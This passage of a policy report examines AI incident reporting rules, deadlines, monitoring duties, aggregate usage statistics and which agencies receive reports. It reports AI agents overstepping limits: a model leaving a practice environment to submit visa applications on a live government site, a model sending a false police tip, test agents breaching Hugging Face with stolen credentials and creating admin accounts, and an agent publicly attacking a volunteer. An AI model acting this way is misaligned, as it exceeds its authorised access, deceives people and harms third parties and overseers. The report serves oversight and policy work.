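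In October, Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by models it had been testing. As Hoefer describes one of them, the company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy did not load, so the model looked for the real form, found it on the State Department's live site and submitted it. It sent 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

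In the other case, a model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October.

| Trigger | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws in the US | Arguable, but California said no | No | No |
| EU AI Act's definition | Disputed | Probably not | Probably not |
| EU Code's cybersecurity deadline | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
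| China's rules on public AI services | No, because they exclude internal tests | No | No |
| US federal "control incident" (voluntary) | Yes | Yes, if significant | Yes, if significant |

The state laws don't cover the visa applications because the relevant part of the definition covers only deception of the developer, and the model submitted false information to the State Department. The EU's definition doesn't cover them because they caused no harm. Only the federal guidance clearly does, since the model left the practice environment that its operator had set, but that guidance is voluntary. It would also have covered the Hugging Face agents by late May, when they first reached the internet.

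Whether the police tip was reportable depended on what the police did with it. If officers had acted on it and hurt someone, the EU's definition could have applied, because it includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly. California's might have applied too, if the state regarded the episode as a loss of control. The model's behaviour and the failure of Anthropic's controls would have been the same either way. A rule that requires a report only when harm happens to follow will give regulators too few cases to learn from.

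### Three clocks

The Philadelphia case shows why a reporting deadline can be less useful than it looks. Police criticised what they described as a roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip. Hoefer distinguishes between when the incident occurs, when the company detects it and when it notifies somebody.

Anthropic detected the tip between seven and 13 weeks after the model sent it, depending on when in July that was. It then notified the police within about three weeks. Every reporting deadline in force or due to start in January runs from detection or later, so even a 72-hour rule could have saved only a couple of weeks. The police would still have spent August and most of September unaware that the tip was false. To shorten the delay before detection, a law would have to require companies to look for such events.

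In other cases the company was slow after detection. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, before telling the government. It then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A deadline counted from detection would have addressed this delay.

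The Hugging Face breach shows that the detection date can be unclear. An internal team saw the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May. Responders found the message board on 27 June and the compromised server on 5 July, but OpenAI did not link its agents to the breach until 20 July. Detection came on 20 July if the rule depends on what the company's leaders understood, but eight weeks earlier if an employee's knowledge is enough. The second reading is better for safety, although it is somewhat harsh on a company whose junior staff saw something odd and did not know what it meant. A law could soften it by requiring only a short notice at that stage.

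The right notification deadline also depends on who is being notified. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. Google told the public nearly two months after its Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during an outside laboratory's test, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) relays Google's explanation that the model had guessed credentials it believed were within the scope of the test. A company that has been hacked needs to know at once so that it can change its passwords, whereas a regulator can usually wait a few days for a better report. A single deadline for both will either delay the warning to the victim or leave too little time to prepare a useful report.

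### Near misses, internal models and attribution

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Both changes would have made a difference in 2026. The Hugging Face agents, the visa applications and the Gemini case all came from tests. For Hugging Face, the events of May and June were near misses, and reports on them would have described the message board weeks before the agents used it to coordinate an attack.

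The state laws already apply to unreleased models, so the larger gap in the United States is in the types of event they cover. In the EU, explicitly covering tests and internal use would remove the argument about the research exclusion.

Arnold and Llerena reach a similar position by asking which events would most change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They would include events that are unexpected, indicate advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or reveal a failure of safety or security. At a minimum, they would require developers to report model theft and loss of control, even if nobody is harmed. They also want agencies to be able to adjust the list, because an event worth reporting in 2026 may be routine and well understood two years later. Their criteria are a sound guide for whoever writes the list, but they would be too loose as a legal trigger because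 an engineer cannot easily judge what would surprise a regulator.

GovAI's recommendation on attribution, or tracing an action to a particular agent and its developer, addresses a different weakness. Hugging Face knew by 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in an account that its agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. They might have taken much longer if they had not already been in contact. The police in Philadelphia presumably had even fewer clues, since a tip written by a model looks like any other.

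Every agent could identify itself to the systems it uses, much as aircraft broadcast a code. This would probably have helped with the visa applications, where the model seems to have made no effort to hide. It would have helped less in the Hugging Face incident, because those agents used stolen credentials and sent traffic through other companies' services. Attributing the actions of agents that break their limits has to rely mainly on the developer's records of what its agents sent and when. A victim could then give a suspected developer a time and an address, and the developer would have to check its records.

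### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. OpenAI's proposal would require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect their systems better throughout development so that models could not get round internal security controls.

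OpenAI defines the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face breach fits this definition almost exactly, and the Gemini case may fit too. The visa applications do not fit, because the form was open to anyone and the model took no information. The police tip does not fit either. An agent that took over OpenAI's own servers would not be covered unless it also threatened another company, even though the agents in the Hugging Face breach took over OpenAI's servers before they threatened another company.

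The word "could" is the most valuable part of the proposal because it would cover failed attempts. The monitoring duty is also valuable because it addresses the delay before detection, which reporting deadlines do not. OpenAI had not applied its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to the tests in July. It estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate after using knowledge of the incident to improve the monitor, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked.

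California would do better to adopt the monitoring duty but use a broader definition. The state could require a report whenever an agent acts without permission on a system outside its assigned environment, whether the system belongs to the developer or someone else. This would cover all three cases in the table.

### Reporting a weakened safety claim

Ortega proposes that developers report any event that weakens a claim in their safety case. This would avoid having to predict what models will do. If OpenAI had claimed that its test environments had no route to the internet, the claim would have failed in late May. The company would have had 24 hours to report this, even though the agents had harmed nobody. The federal definition of a control incident would have applied just as early, but companies are free to ignore it.

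As written, however, the proposal would probably have missed the incident. Ortega limits it to publicly deployed systems and requires a developer to write the safety case before public release. The prototype was never going to be released, so it would have had no safety case. Ortega notes that developers could in principle also write one for internal use, an extension that the events of 2026 make essential.

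GPT-5.6 Sol would have had a safety case, but OpenAI might have argued that the breach did not weaken it. A safety case for a released model describes the model with its safeguards on, and these agents ran without them. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. A company could cite that result to argue that its claims about the released product still held. The counterargument is that the breach revealed an ability that only the safeguards were holding back, so the claims now rested on less evidence. Both positions are reasonable, so a government should not leave the company to decide whether a breach weakens its safety case.

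The visa applications and the police tip may not fall within the trigger's scope, because Ortega's safety cases concern only extreme threats to national security, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. A stray visa application doesn't weaken any claim about those threats, although it may weaken a claim that the developer can keep its agents inside a practice environment. The trigger works best as a supplement to a list of observable events, to cover incidents that nobody thought to list.

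### Volume, cost and the advantage of large companies

Broader triggers would produce more reports. METR has documented dozens more cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions, across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Regulators have few people to read the reports. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the EU's evaluation unit.

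Dozens of reports are manageable. If five companies each sent one a week, the EU's unit would receive 260 a year, or about seven per staff member. The number could rise much higher once companies looked systematically, and it would then depend heavily on what counts as one event. While containing the July incident, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. If each of these counted as a separate event, one incident would produce more than 300 reports. The law should therefore let a developer group related events into a single report and update it.

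To limit the burden further, Arnold and Llerena suggest putting most events into periodic reports, which developers could aggregate and anonymise. If writing a full account would distract engineers from containing an incident, the developer could send a simple notice first. They think even events like the Hugging Face breach may allow a more relaxed timetable. This seems right for the full analysis but too lenient for the first notice, since OpenAI's agents were still active inside OpenAI's own network six days after they had left Hugging Face's.

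A legal minimum standard for testing would address the fear that developers would test less if tests could lead to reports. A company could not reduce its reports by skipping required tests, although it could still skip any others.

Cost is a more serious objection to monitoring than to reporting. OpenAI said its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work", delayed its research and used a meaningful amount of computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, cites an executive who suggests that requiring such safeguards could help OpenAI keep its lead, because competitors may be less able to afford them. OpenAI's change of mind about SB 53 is a fair reason for suspicion, since it was already paying for these safeguards when it asked California to impose them on everyone.

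The objection about cost is weaker here than in most industries, because the state laws apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and those companies can afford to file reports. Monitoring costs more than reporting, and its cost grows with the number of agents a company runs. A small laboratory with a few test runs would therefore pay less than OpenAI, though perhaps more in proportion to its budget. A state could publish free monitoring tools, or require the most intensive monitoring only for models with strong hacking abilities.

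Voluntary reporting puts companies at a competitive disadvantage because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, those that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic are now answering the Commission's questions partly because they disclosed what happened. A competitor with weaker monitoring may have had similar incidents without noticing them, and under the present rules it would face no penalty for missing them.

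## Detecting and counting use above a threshold

A developer cannot report misuse it has not noticed, and a count of suspicious users means little without the number of users it came from. Suppose the developer of Alder, the hypothetical model that helps novices plan virology work, releases it to the public in July. The government knows from the February notification what Alder can do. It now wants to know how many people are using that ability and for what. Several organisations each have part of this information.

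### Who can see what

| Observer | What it can see | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prompts, answers and account activity on its own servers | What people do with the answers, and copies running elsewhere |
| Company building on the model | Its own customers and what they use the product for | The same person's activity in other products |
| Cloud provider | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | The content of the sessions |
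| Victim | The damage | Which model was involved, if any |

Developers are best placed to see early warning signs. Anthropic, for example, detected and disrupted a campaign in which Chinese-linked hackers used its coding tool to speed up espionage in several countries. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) describe a "detection asymmetry" in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. The warning signs are visible almost only to developers, who have the least incentive to report them, while hospitals and police forces that could recognise the harm never see the conversation that led to it. A developer may also notice a warning sign and not report it. One of the ten incidents they studied is an allegation that OpenAI's systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and that the company did not alert the authorities.

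Logs have gaps even on the developer's own servers. Under some business customers' contracts, the developer keeps no copy of their sessions. Monitoring software can also fail. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A developer could therefore unknowingly report a count that is too low. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, so asking the agent what it did is no substitute for a log.

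A company that builds a product on Alder knows things about its use that Alder's developer does not. For example, if a tutoring app sends all its pupils' questions through one account, the developer sees a single very busy customer. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a review by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, suggests that app companies may be best placed to collect usage data, and model developers to combine and publish it. But privacy rules may prevent app companies from passing the data on, or competition may make them unwilling to.

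Identity checks let a developer add up what one person does across several accounts, but they fail when someone resells access. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers are combining hacking software with cheap open models or with "illegal API resellers", who sell on access to a company's model. If a reseller with 500 customers passes the identity check, those customers remain unchecked and look like one person in the developer's records. Identity checks also don't reveal intent, so a trained virologist with a real name and a university address could pass and still be dangerous.

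Cloud providers see less of what a model is used for, but a provider may be the only company that knows a customer is running a large downloaded model. Even so, a bill for 200 chips looks much the same whether the customer is designing vaccines or writing malware.

Victims often notice harm that nobody else does, as Hugging Face did in July, but they can seldom trace its source. Gomez and colleagues describe a case in which a volunteer rejected a coding agent's contribution to a software project, and the agent then researched the volunteer and attacked them publicly. The agent's operator and the model behind it remain unidentified. In another case, Russian military intelligence funded a series of influence campaigns that used AI to mass-produce fake news. Intelligence services, journalists and media auditors uncovered the pattern, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that even pooling every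 developer's data would not have revealed it.

### California's summaries of internal use

The closest existing duty to reporting above-threshold use covers a developer's internal use of its own models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The developer must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it communicates to the office in writing. Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the portal for filing these summaries.

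The law does not list what a summary must contain. Alder's developer could write that it assessed the model in September and judged the risk from internal use low because of its access controls. The office would not learn from this how many of the 300 employees could use Alder without its filters, how long its agents ran unsupervised, or how many alerts the monitoring software had raised. The developer can be brief, but it must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

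The summaries also leave out customers and any danger too small to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. They are confidential, and within the office only staff with a specific need to know may see them. There appears to be no public count of how many companies have filed one.

A three-month reporting interval is long compared with the life of a new model. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement on 7 April. If a company had filed its last summary on 20 February, the next would be due on 20 May, six weeks after the announcement. Delaney and colleagues propose an update within 14 days whenever a change invalidates the developer's earlier argument that internal use is safe.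 A more capable model or a version without safety filters would normally invalidate that argument. The quarterly report would remain in case many small changes added up to a large one.

They also propose that developers update certain figures every quarter even if little else has changed, including the number of people with access, usage statistics and security incidents. Developers would report any worrying behaviour by the model, with a deliberately low bar for inclusion, and explain why they had left out any recommended evidence. Charnock and colleagues would add some questions about use that have short factual answers:

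- On which tasks does the company use the model?
- Do its agents typically run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- Roughly how many employees have access, and how senior are they?

If experts went from reviewing 80% of changes to reviewing 15% within two quarters, an official would learn more from that drop than from another statement that the risk was low.

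The two proposals define internal use differently. Delaney and colleagues focus on systems riskier than anything the developer has released, while Charnock and colleagues include any model that does sensitive work such as writing training code, even if the public can also use it. The wider definition is better for counting use, because a released model can still introduce a flaw into its successor. It would also produce longer reports, so a government could reasonably ask for full detail only on the riskiest system.

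The EU's Code of Practice goes a little further than California by requiring a description of how a model has been used and is expected to be used, including in developing other models, but it does not specify any figures either. California may tighten its own rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on 18 November, including wider incident reporting and transparency about automated AI research, but none of them is law yet.

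### One dangerous session in a million

Alder's customers generate far too many sessions for anyone to read, so the developer uses a classifier, a smaller model that scans each session and flags the suspicious ones. Suppose there are 100 million sessions in a quarter and one in a million is dangerous. The classifier catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. (These rates are invented, and a real classifier could do better or worse.)

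dangerous sessions = 100,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 100

true flags = 100 × 0.9 = 90

false flags ≈ 100,000,000 × 0.001 = 100,000

Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct, even though the classifier correctly clears 99.9% of harmless sessions. For half the flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 1.1 million.

If the developer had to report every flag, officials would receive about 100,000 reports on innocent people each quarter, including biology teachers and thriller writers, and would face the same problem as with banks' suspicious activity reports. Nor would changes in the total reliably show whether dangerous use was rising or falling. If the number of dangerous sessions doubled to 200, the number of flags would rise from 100,090 to 100,180, less than 0.1%. But if the developer made the classifier slightly more cautious, so that it wrongly flagged 0.2%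 of harmless sessions, the number of flags would roughly double even though the number of dangerous sessions had not changed.

A second stage of review reduces the flagged sessions to a number that people can read. Suppose another system re-examines each flagged session together with the account's history, and keeps the flag on 90% of the dangerous sessions and 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 81 dangerous sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about one in 13 is dangerous. At ten minutes each, one person could read these 1,081 sessions in about four and a half weeks, whereas reading all the sessions originally flagged would take nine people a year.

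If the human reviewers then recognise 95% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly confirm 1% of the rest, the developer has 87 confirmed cases, of which 77 are real. This number is usable for reporting, but the whole process misses 23 of the 100 dangerous sessions, while the classifier alone misses ten.

The calculation assumes that the second stage makes different mistakes from the first. If both systems respond to the same words, the second will probably also flag the biology teacher whom the classifier flagged. If the second stage passed on 20% of the harmless flags instead of 1%, the human reviewers would have about 20,000 to read. The second stage should therefore use other evidence, such as whether the customer works at a known laboratory or has asked how to avoid the checks on DNA orders.

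The cases the classifier misses are harder to count. The ten dangerous sessions it failed to flag are among almost 100 million harmless ones, so if the developer read 10,000 unflagged sessions at random, it would have about a one in 1,000 chance of finding even one. The developer can instead plant dangerous requests of its own and count how many get through every stage. The resulting estimate is useful but probably too favorable, because real attackers may be more inventive than the developer's testers. A government could improve it by having outside testers write the planted requests, without telling the developer when to expect them.

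### Harm that builds up over many users

Some harms build up across many sessions, none of which is worth confirming by itself. At the peak of one episode, users of xAI's Grok were making about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues would rate each image as moderately severe on its own but the whole episode as severe or catastrophic. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together.

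Related incidents can at least be grouped. DORA, the EU's rules for financial companies, requires a bank to combine computer failures with the same root cause and assess them as one. Gomez and colleagues tested a reporting framework with a similar step, and the framework escalated the Grok episode only because of that step.

Grouping works less well for what they call "standing conditions", harms that continue at a low level across a large population with no clear beginning or end. They cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. In a separate analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, researchers found a severe potential for "disempowerment" in fewer than one in 1,000, but the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. A rule based on events handles such conditions badly,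 because it either counts them as incidents and is permanently triggered, or excludes them and requires no report at all.

Banks have a similar problem with fraud, which never stops. They track their losses against a normal level and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England also requires firms to define the point at which a disruption to an important service would become intolerable. Gomez and colleagues propose adapting this approach to AI in three steps:

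1. Developers and regulators agree on categories of harm. OpenAI's "risk factors" and the "disempowerment" in the Claude study overlap but don't measure the same thing, so nobody can add or compare them.
2. Developers measure these categories continuously. So far they have published occasional research snapshots.
3. Regulators set tolerances. A developer would have to report a sudden jump above the baseline, a sustained rise over a set period, or a rate above a fixed limit.

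Suppose the baseline is 0.07% of weekly users and the tolerance is 0.08% for four weeks in a row. For a service with 700 million weekly users, the difference is 70,000 people. Chance variation is negligible at that scale, so a breach would mean either user behaviour or the measurement method had changed. A small companion app with 20,000 users would average 14 cases a week and could easily have 20 by chance. Its developer would have to pool its figures with those of other apps. Gomez and colleagues expect reliable baselines to require combining data across developers anyway.

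A regulator that bases its tolerance on today's level implicitly accepts today's harm, so it should also set an absolute ceiling. It should keep the baseline year fixed, as with capability thresholds. The prevalence figure shows how many users may need help. To estimate how many of them the model harmed, the regulator also needs a comparison group, because some of those 500,000 people would have had the same symptoms without using a chatbot.

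Tolerances would also be useful for dangerous capabilities. If the share of Alder's users who asked how to evade the checks on DNA orders rose from two to nine in a million, the government should hear about it even if no individual user had done anything reportable. Gomez and colleagues recommend doing the steps in order, because if tolerances come first, each developer will in effect set its own baseline. That order is right for psychological harm, where the categories are still disputed. But developers already have working categories for attempts to get help with a weapon, and a government could start with those and refine them later.

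### What an aggregate report could contain

An aggregate report gives totals for a period and does not identify users. For Alder's first two quarters on public release, it might look like this:

| | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions the developer could scan | 60 million | 100 million |
| Sessions it could not scan | 5 million | 40 million |
| Active accounts | 3 million | 4 million |
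| Flagged sessions | 60,054 | 100,090 |
| Sessions left after the second stage | 649 | 1,081 |
| Confirmed cases | 52 | 87 |
| Accounts behind the confirmed cases | 40 | 12 |
| Planted dangerous requests caught by the whole process | 77% | 77% |

Confirmed cases rose by two-thirds, but the rate was 0.87 per million scanned sessions in both quarters. The other rows are more worrying. In the third quarter, most of the accounts involved had a single confirmed session, but in the fourth quarter 12 accounts had about seven each, which suggests a few persistent people. The share of sessions that the developer could not scan grew from 8% to 29%, perhaps because a large customer had moved to a contract without logs, and nobody knows the rate of misuse in those sessions.

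Each figure needs a definition that stays the same across reports. A "session" could be one question or a week's work by an agent, and an "account" could be a student or a bank with 50,000 staff. When the developer replaces its classifier, it should run the old and new versions on the same sample for one quarter so that officials can tell whether a change in the figures comes from the classifier or from actual use. The developer should report a confirmed case that points to an imminent attack under the event triggers, without waiting for the end of the quarter.

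Pratt and Tanjaya list further breakdowns that developers could publish, including use by country, industry and purpose, and the applications that companies have built on the model. Officials could use these to see, for example, whether confirmed cases came mainly from one app with weak identity checks. The transparency reports that online platforms publish under the EU's Digital Services Act are a precedent. Pratt and Tanjaya found that developers of closed models monitor for abuse, but found little evidence that they share summaries of the results. Large companies, at least, therefore probably already have most of the data needed for an aggregate report.

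### Privacy and trade secrets

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' plans. A government that received the sessions themselves would gain a means of mass surveillance, and users with innocent but sensitive questions might move to a model that nobody monitors. Reporting only totals avoids most of this danger, but small totals can still identify someone. If a report lists one confirmed case among users at veterinary institutes in Luxembourg, colleagues may be able to guess who it was. Statistical agencies usually merge or withhold very small groups to prevent this.

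Privacy-preserving usage studies offer a partial answer. Pratt and Tanjaya cite Anthropic's Clio as an early example. In Clio, a model summarises each conversation without personal details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only descriptions of groups above a minimum size. A developer could use such a tool to report that 3% of Alder's sessions concerned laboratory methods, without any employee reading the sessions.

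The minimum group size makes a tool like this unsuitable for finding rare dangers. Alder's 100 dangerous sessions might be spread across 60 topics, and none of those groups would be large enough to appear. Clio-style studies can supply the denominators and the trends in ordinary use, but finding the dangerous sessions still requires a classifier and then a person to read a small number of real conversations.

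Companies also worry about competitors. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of use could reveal how a company trains its models, and that how it divides its computing power could reveal a new training run long before release. If the public learned that one company had moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might feel they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing general summaries and giving the details only to regulators or trusted outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements. Companies could also publish some figures after a delay, or as percentages instead of amounts.

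Delaney and colleagues would put information about safeguards against rogue employees in a separate confidential annex, since a list of the monitoring systems would help anyone trying to avoid them. Similarly, if Alder's developer published which requests its classifier missed, malicious customers could use that information to evade it. Disclosing the total number of sessions and confirmed cases carries much less risk, so trade secrecy is a weak reason for withholding those figures from a regulator, and embarrassment may be the stronger motive. Charnock and colleagues admit that no arrangement can remove the risk that a regulator will dislike what it reads.

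### Models that run on people's own machines

None of these counts exists for an open-weight model that people run on their own computers. The developer has no logs or accounts, and the website that hosts the files can count only downloads. One download might lead to no sessions, or to millions if a company copies the model to servers in every office. A quarterly report on such a model would have no reliable denominator, and its confirmed cases would be only those that victims happened to discover.

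This blind spot already matters for cyberattacks. Martin reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and names cheap open models as one reason. The victims told the agency about these attacks. It found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, which suggests that open models have so far mainly made ordinary attacks faster and cheaper.

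In October 2026 the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University published a memo by Matias and Zhang on how New York could respond. They argue that incident reporting should cover the whole supply chain. Suppose a company downloads an open model called Cedar, a second turns it into a bookkeeping agent, and an accountancy firm uses the agent to pay invoices. If the agent pays the wrong people, the accountancy firm will notice first. The company that built the agent may know what tools it had, and Cedar's developer may learn whether the same fault has appeared elsewhere, but only if somebody passes the report up the chain.

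Matias and Zhang would also judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. By early 2026, they note, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. The small companies behind many of these products have no compliance department, so the memo recommends infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. It also calls for common standards for reporting and analysing incidents. Without them, the accountancy firm might report "a payment error" without mentioning the AI agent.

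The proposal would reach businesses that use open models in good faith, which probably account for most of the accidents, but not criminals who run models at home. To learn about criminal use, a government depends on victims and the security companies that investigate for them. Investigators could record in every report whether they found model files, prompts or other traces of an AI agent on the affected machines. With enough of these reports, officials could estimate what share of investigated attacks involved an open model, but not how many people were using one.

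## Choosing who receives the reports

An accountancy firm whose AI agent pays the wrong people might report the mistake to its bank, the police, a data protection regulator or the company that built the agent. Each would see only that firm's problem and might not notice that 40 other firms had the same fault. A government can add AI to its existing reporting channels, create one office for AI incidents, or keep the existing channels and add a single point of contact that routes reports among them.

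### Three structures

The United States has a single point of contact for spills. A company that releases a large amount of oil or a hazardous substance calls the National Response Center, which the Coast Guard staffs around the clock. The duty officer does not clean anything up or decide who was at fault. They write down what escaped, where and how much, and pass the report to the federal official responsible for that area, so the caller doesn't need to know which agency has jurisdiction. (For many chemicals the company must still notify state and local planners separately, so even this system has not got down to one call.)

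| | Existing channels | One AI office | Contact point that routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | A specialist in the sector | A specialist in AI | A duty officer |
| Main strength | Knows the users and has legal powers | Can spot one fault in many sectors | The reporter does not have to choose |
| Main weakness | Misses faults that cross sectors | Knows little about hospitals or banks | Depends on agencies acting on what they get |
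| Cost of starting | Low | High | Moderate |

In 2023 a US advisory committee favoured sending AI incidents to existing regulators, the cheapest option. Dixon and Frase object that some incidents would fall into gaps between regulators because a general-purpose model belongs to no sector. They also point to hospital reporting in the US, where more than half the states based their mandatory systems on the same national list of serious events. Some states copied the list exactly and others changed the events or definitions, so the results were too inconsistent to combine into national figures.

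Dixon and Frase propose a "federated" framework, in which one authority sets minimum requirements for every report and each agency adapts them to its own field. A hospital could report the patient's condition and a bank the sum lost, but both would record the model, its version and what it did, so that their reports could be compared. The framework doesn't specify who should receive the reports. Dixon and Frase would accept a government agency, a professional association or another independent body.

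The Stanford design in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) draws on a comparison of 11 American reporting systems and recommends extending existing ones where possible. A fault in an AI medical device would go to the FDA's system and one in an aircraft to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, with cross-references to alert other agencies. A central intake would receive the reports and pass them securely to whichever agency has the expertise. Developers would have to report only a narrow set of severe events at first, while users and app companies could report voluntarily.

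The argument for building on existing agencies is partly about money. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon alone had put $4 billion into Anthropic. A regulator such as the FDA already has staff, a database and the power to order recalls. Universities could supply some of the missing expertise. After the Morris worm disrupted the early internet in 1988, the Pentagon's research agency and Carnegie Mellon University set up a centre that still coordinates responses to software flaws.

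The Stanford design works well for its purpose, reporting harm that appears after release, but it has no obvious place for a threshold notification. The FDA could do little with a notification that Alder, the invented model from earlier sections, can help novices plan virology work. The best structure is therefore a contact point backed by a small AI office. The contact point would send a report of a wrong drug dose to the medical regulator and copy it to the AI office, which could check whether the same model had made similar mistakes in a bank or a school. Threshold notifications, reports on above-threshold use and reports of agents exceeding their limits would go straight to the AI office.

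### Offices that already receive reports

California chose its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which otherwise deals with wildfires and earthquakes, to receive the reports. Developers and members of the public can file incident reports in confidence through a portal on the web page of the state's cybersecurity centre. An emergency office is a sensible recipient for reports of an imminent attack, because it works at night and knows whom to call, but it is a less obvious choice for judging whether a developer's safety argument is sound. SB 53 allows Cal OES to pass reports to the federal government and other state agencies but does not require it to, so a report about Alder could fail to reach them.

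New York placed its new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Since 2017, the department has required financial companies to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline the state's AI law now sets. Its staff are used to chasing late or vague reports. But the department has the power to punish, so developers will probably tell it little more than the law requires.

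In the EU, who receives a report depends on the type of product. The provider of a model with systemic risk reports to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk system will report to the authority of the country where the incident happened. If an app built on Alder harmed a job applicant in Lyon, the app company would report to a French authority and Alder's developer would report to the AI Office. National authorities must inform the Commission of serious incidents, so both reports should eventually reach it. Commission staff would still have to recognize that the reports describe the same event, which will be hard unless both companies name the model.

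### The US federal channel since October 2026

The US government began building its own reporting channel after Anthropic disclosed that its models had filed visa applications and sent a false tip to the police. On 9 October, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), said developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force cannot fine a company that does not report, because it has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), although *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes the requirement as a mandate.

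The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system through which developers warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. A day later, NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices. Hoefer explains that these create channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

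Little has been settled since then. At a meeting on 12 November, the task force discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents but adopted none, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026). One of the task force's three subcommittees deals with incident reporting and response. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists dividing responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as remaining work.

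A developer whose agent has exceeded its limits could therefore report the incident to NIST, NSA, CISA or, once it exists, Michael's system. NIST could use the report to write better standards, NSA could compare it with intelligence on foreign hackers, and CISA could warn other companies. None of the three regulates AI developers, so developers should find it easier to be frank with them, much as pilots are franker with NASA than with the aviation regulator. The Defense Department is a less neutral host because it also buys AI. A single federal contact point, with the agencies sharing the reports it receives, would be better than four.

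The channel's bigger weakness is that nobody has to use it. Dixon and Frase report that New York's mandatory system for hospitals recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system collected 176 from the state over a similar period. The voluntary system asked only for events that caused death or serious harm, which probably explains part of the gap. Even so, an official who received three voluntary reports from AI developers in a quarter could not tell whether there had been three incidents or 200. Threats from the White House may persuade the large companies to report for now, but they give smaller ones no definition or deadline to follow.

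### Cyber incident reporting as a host

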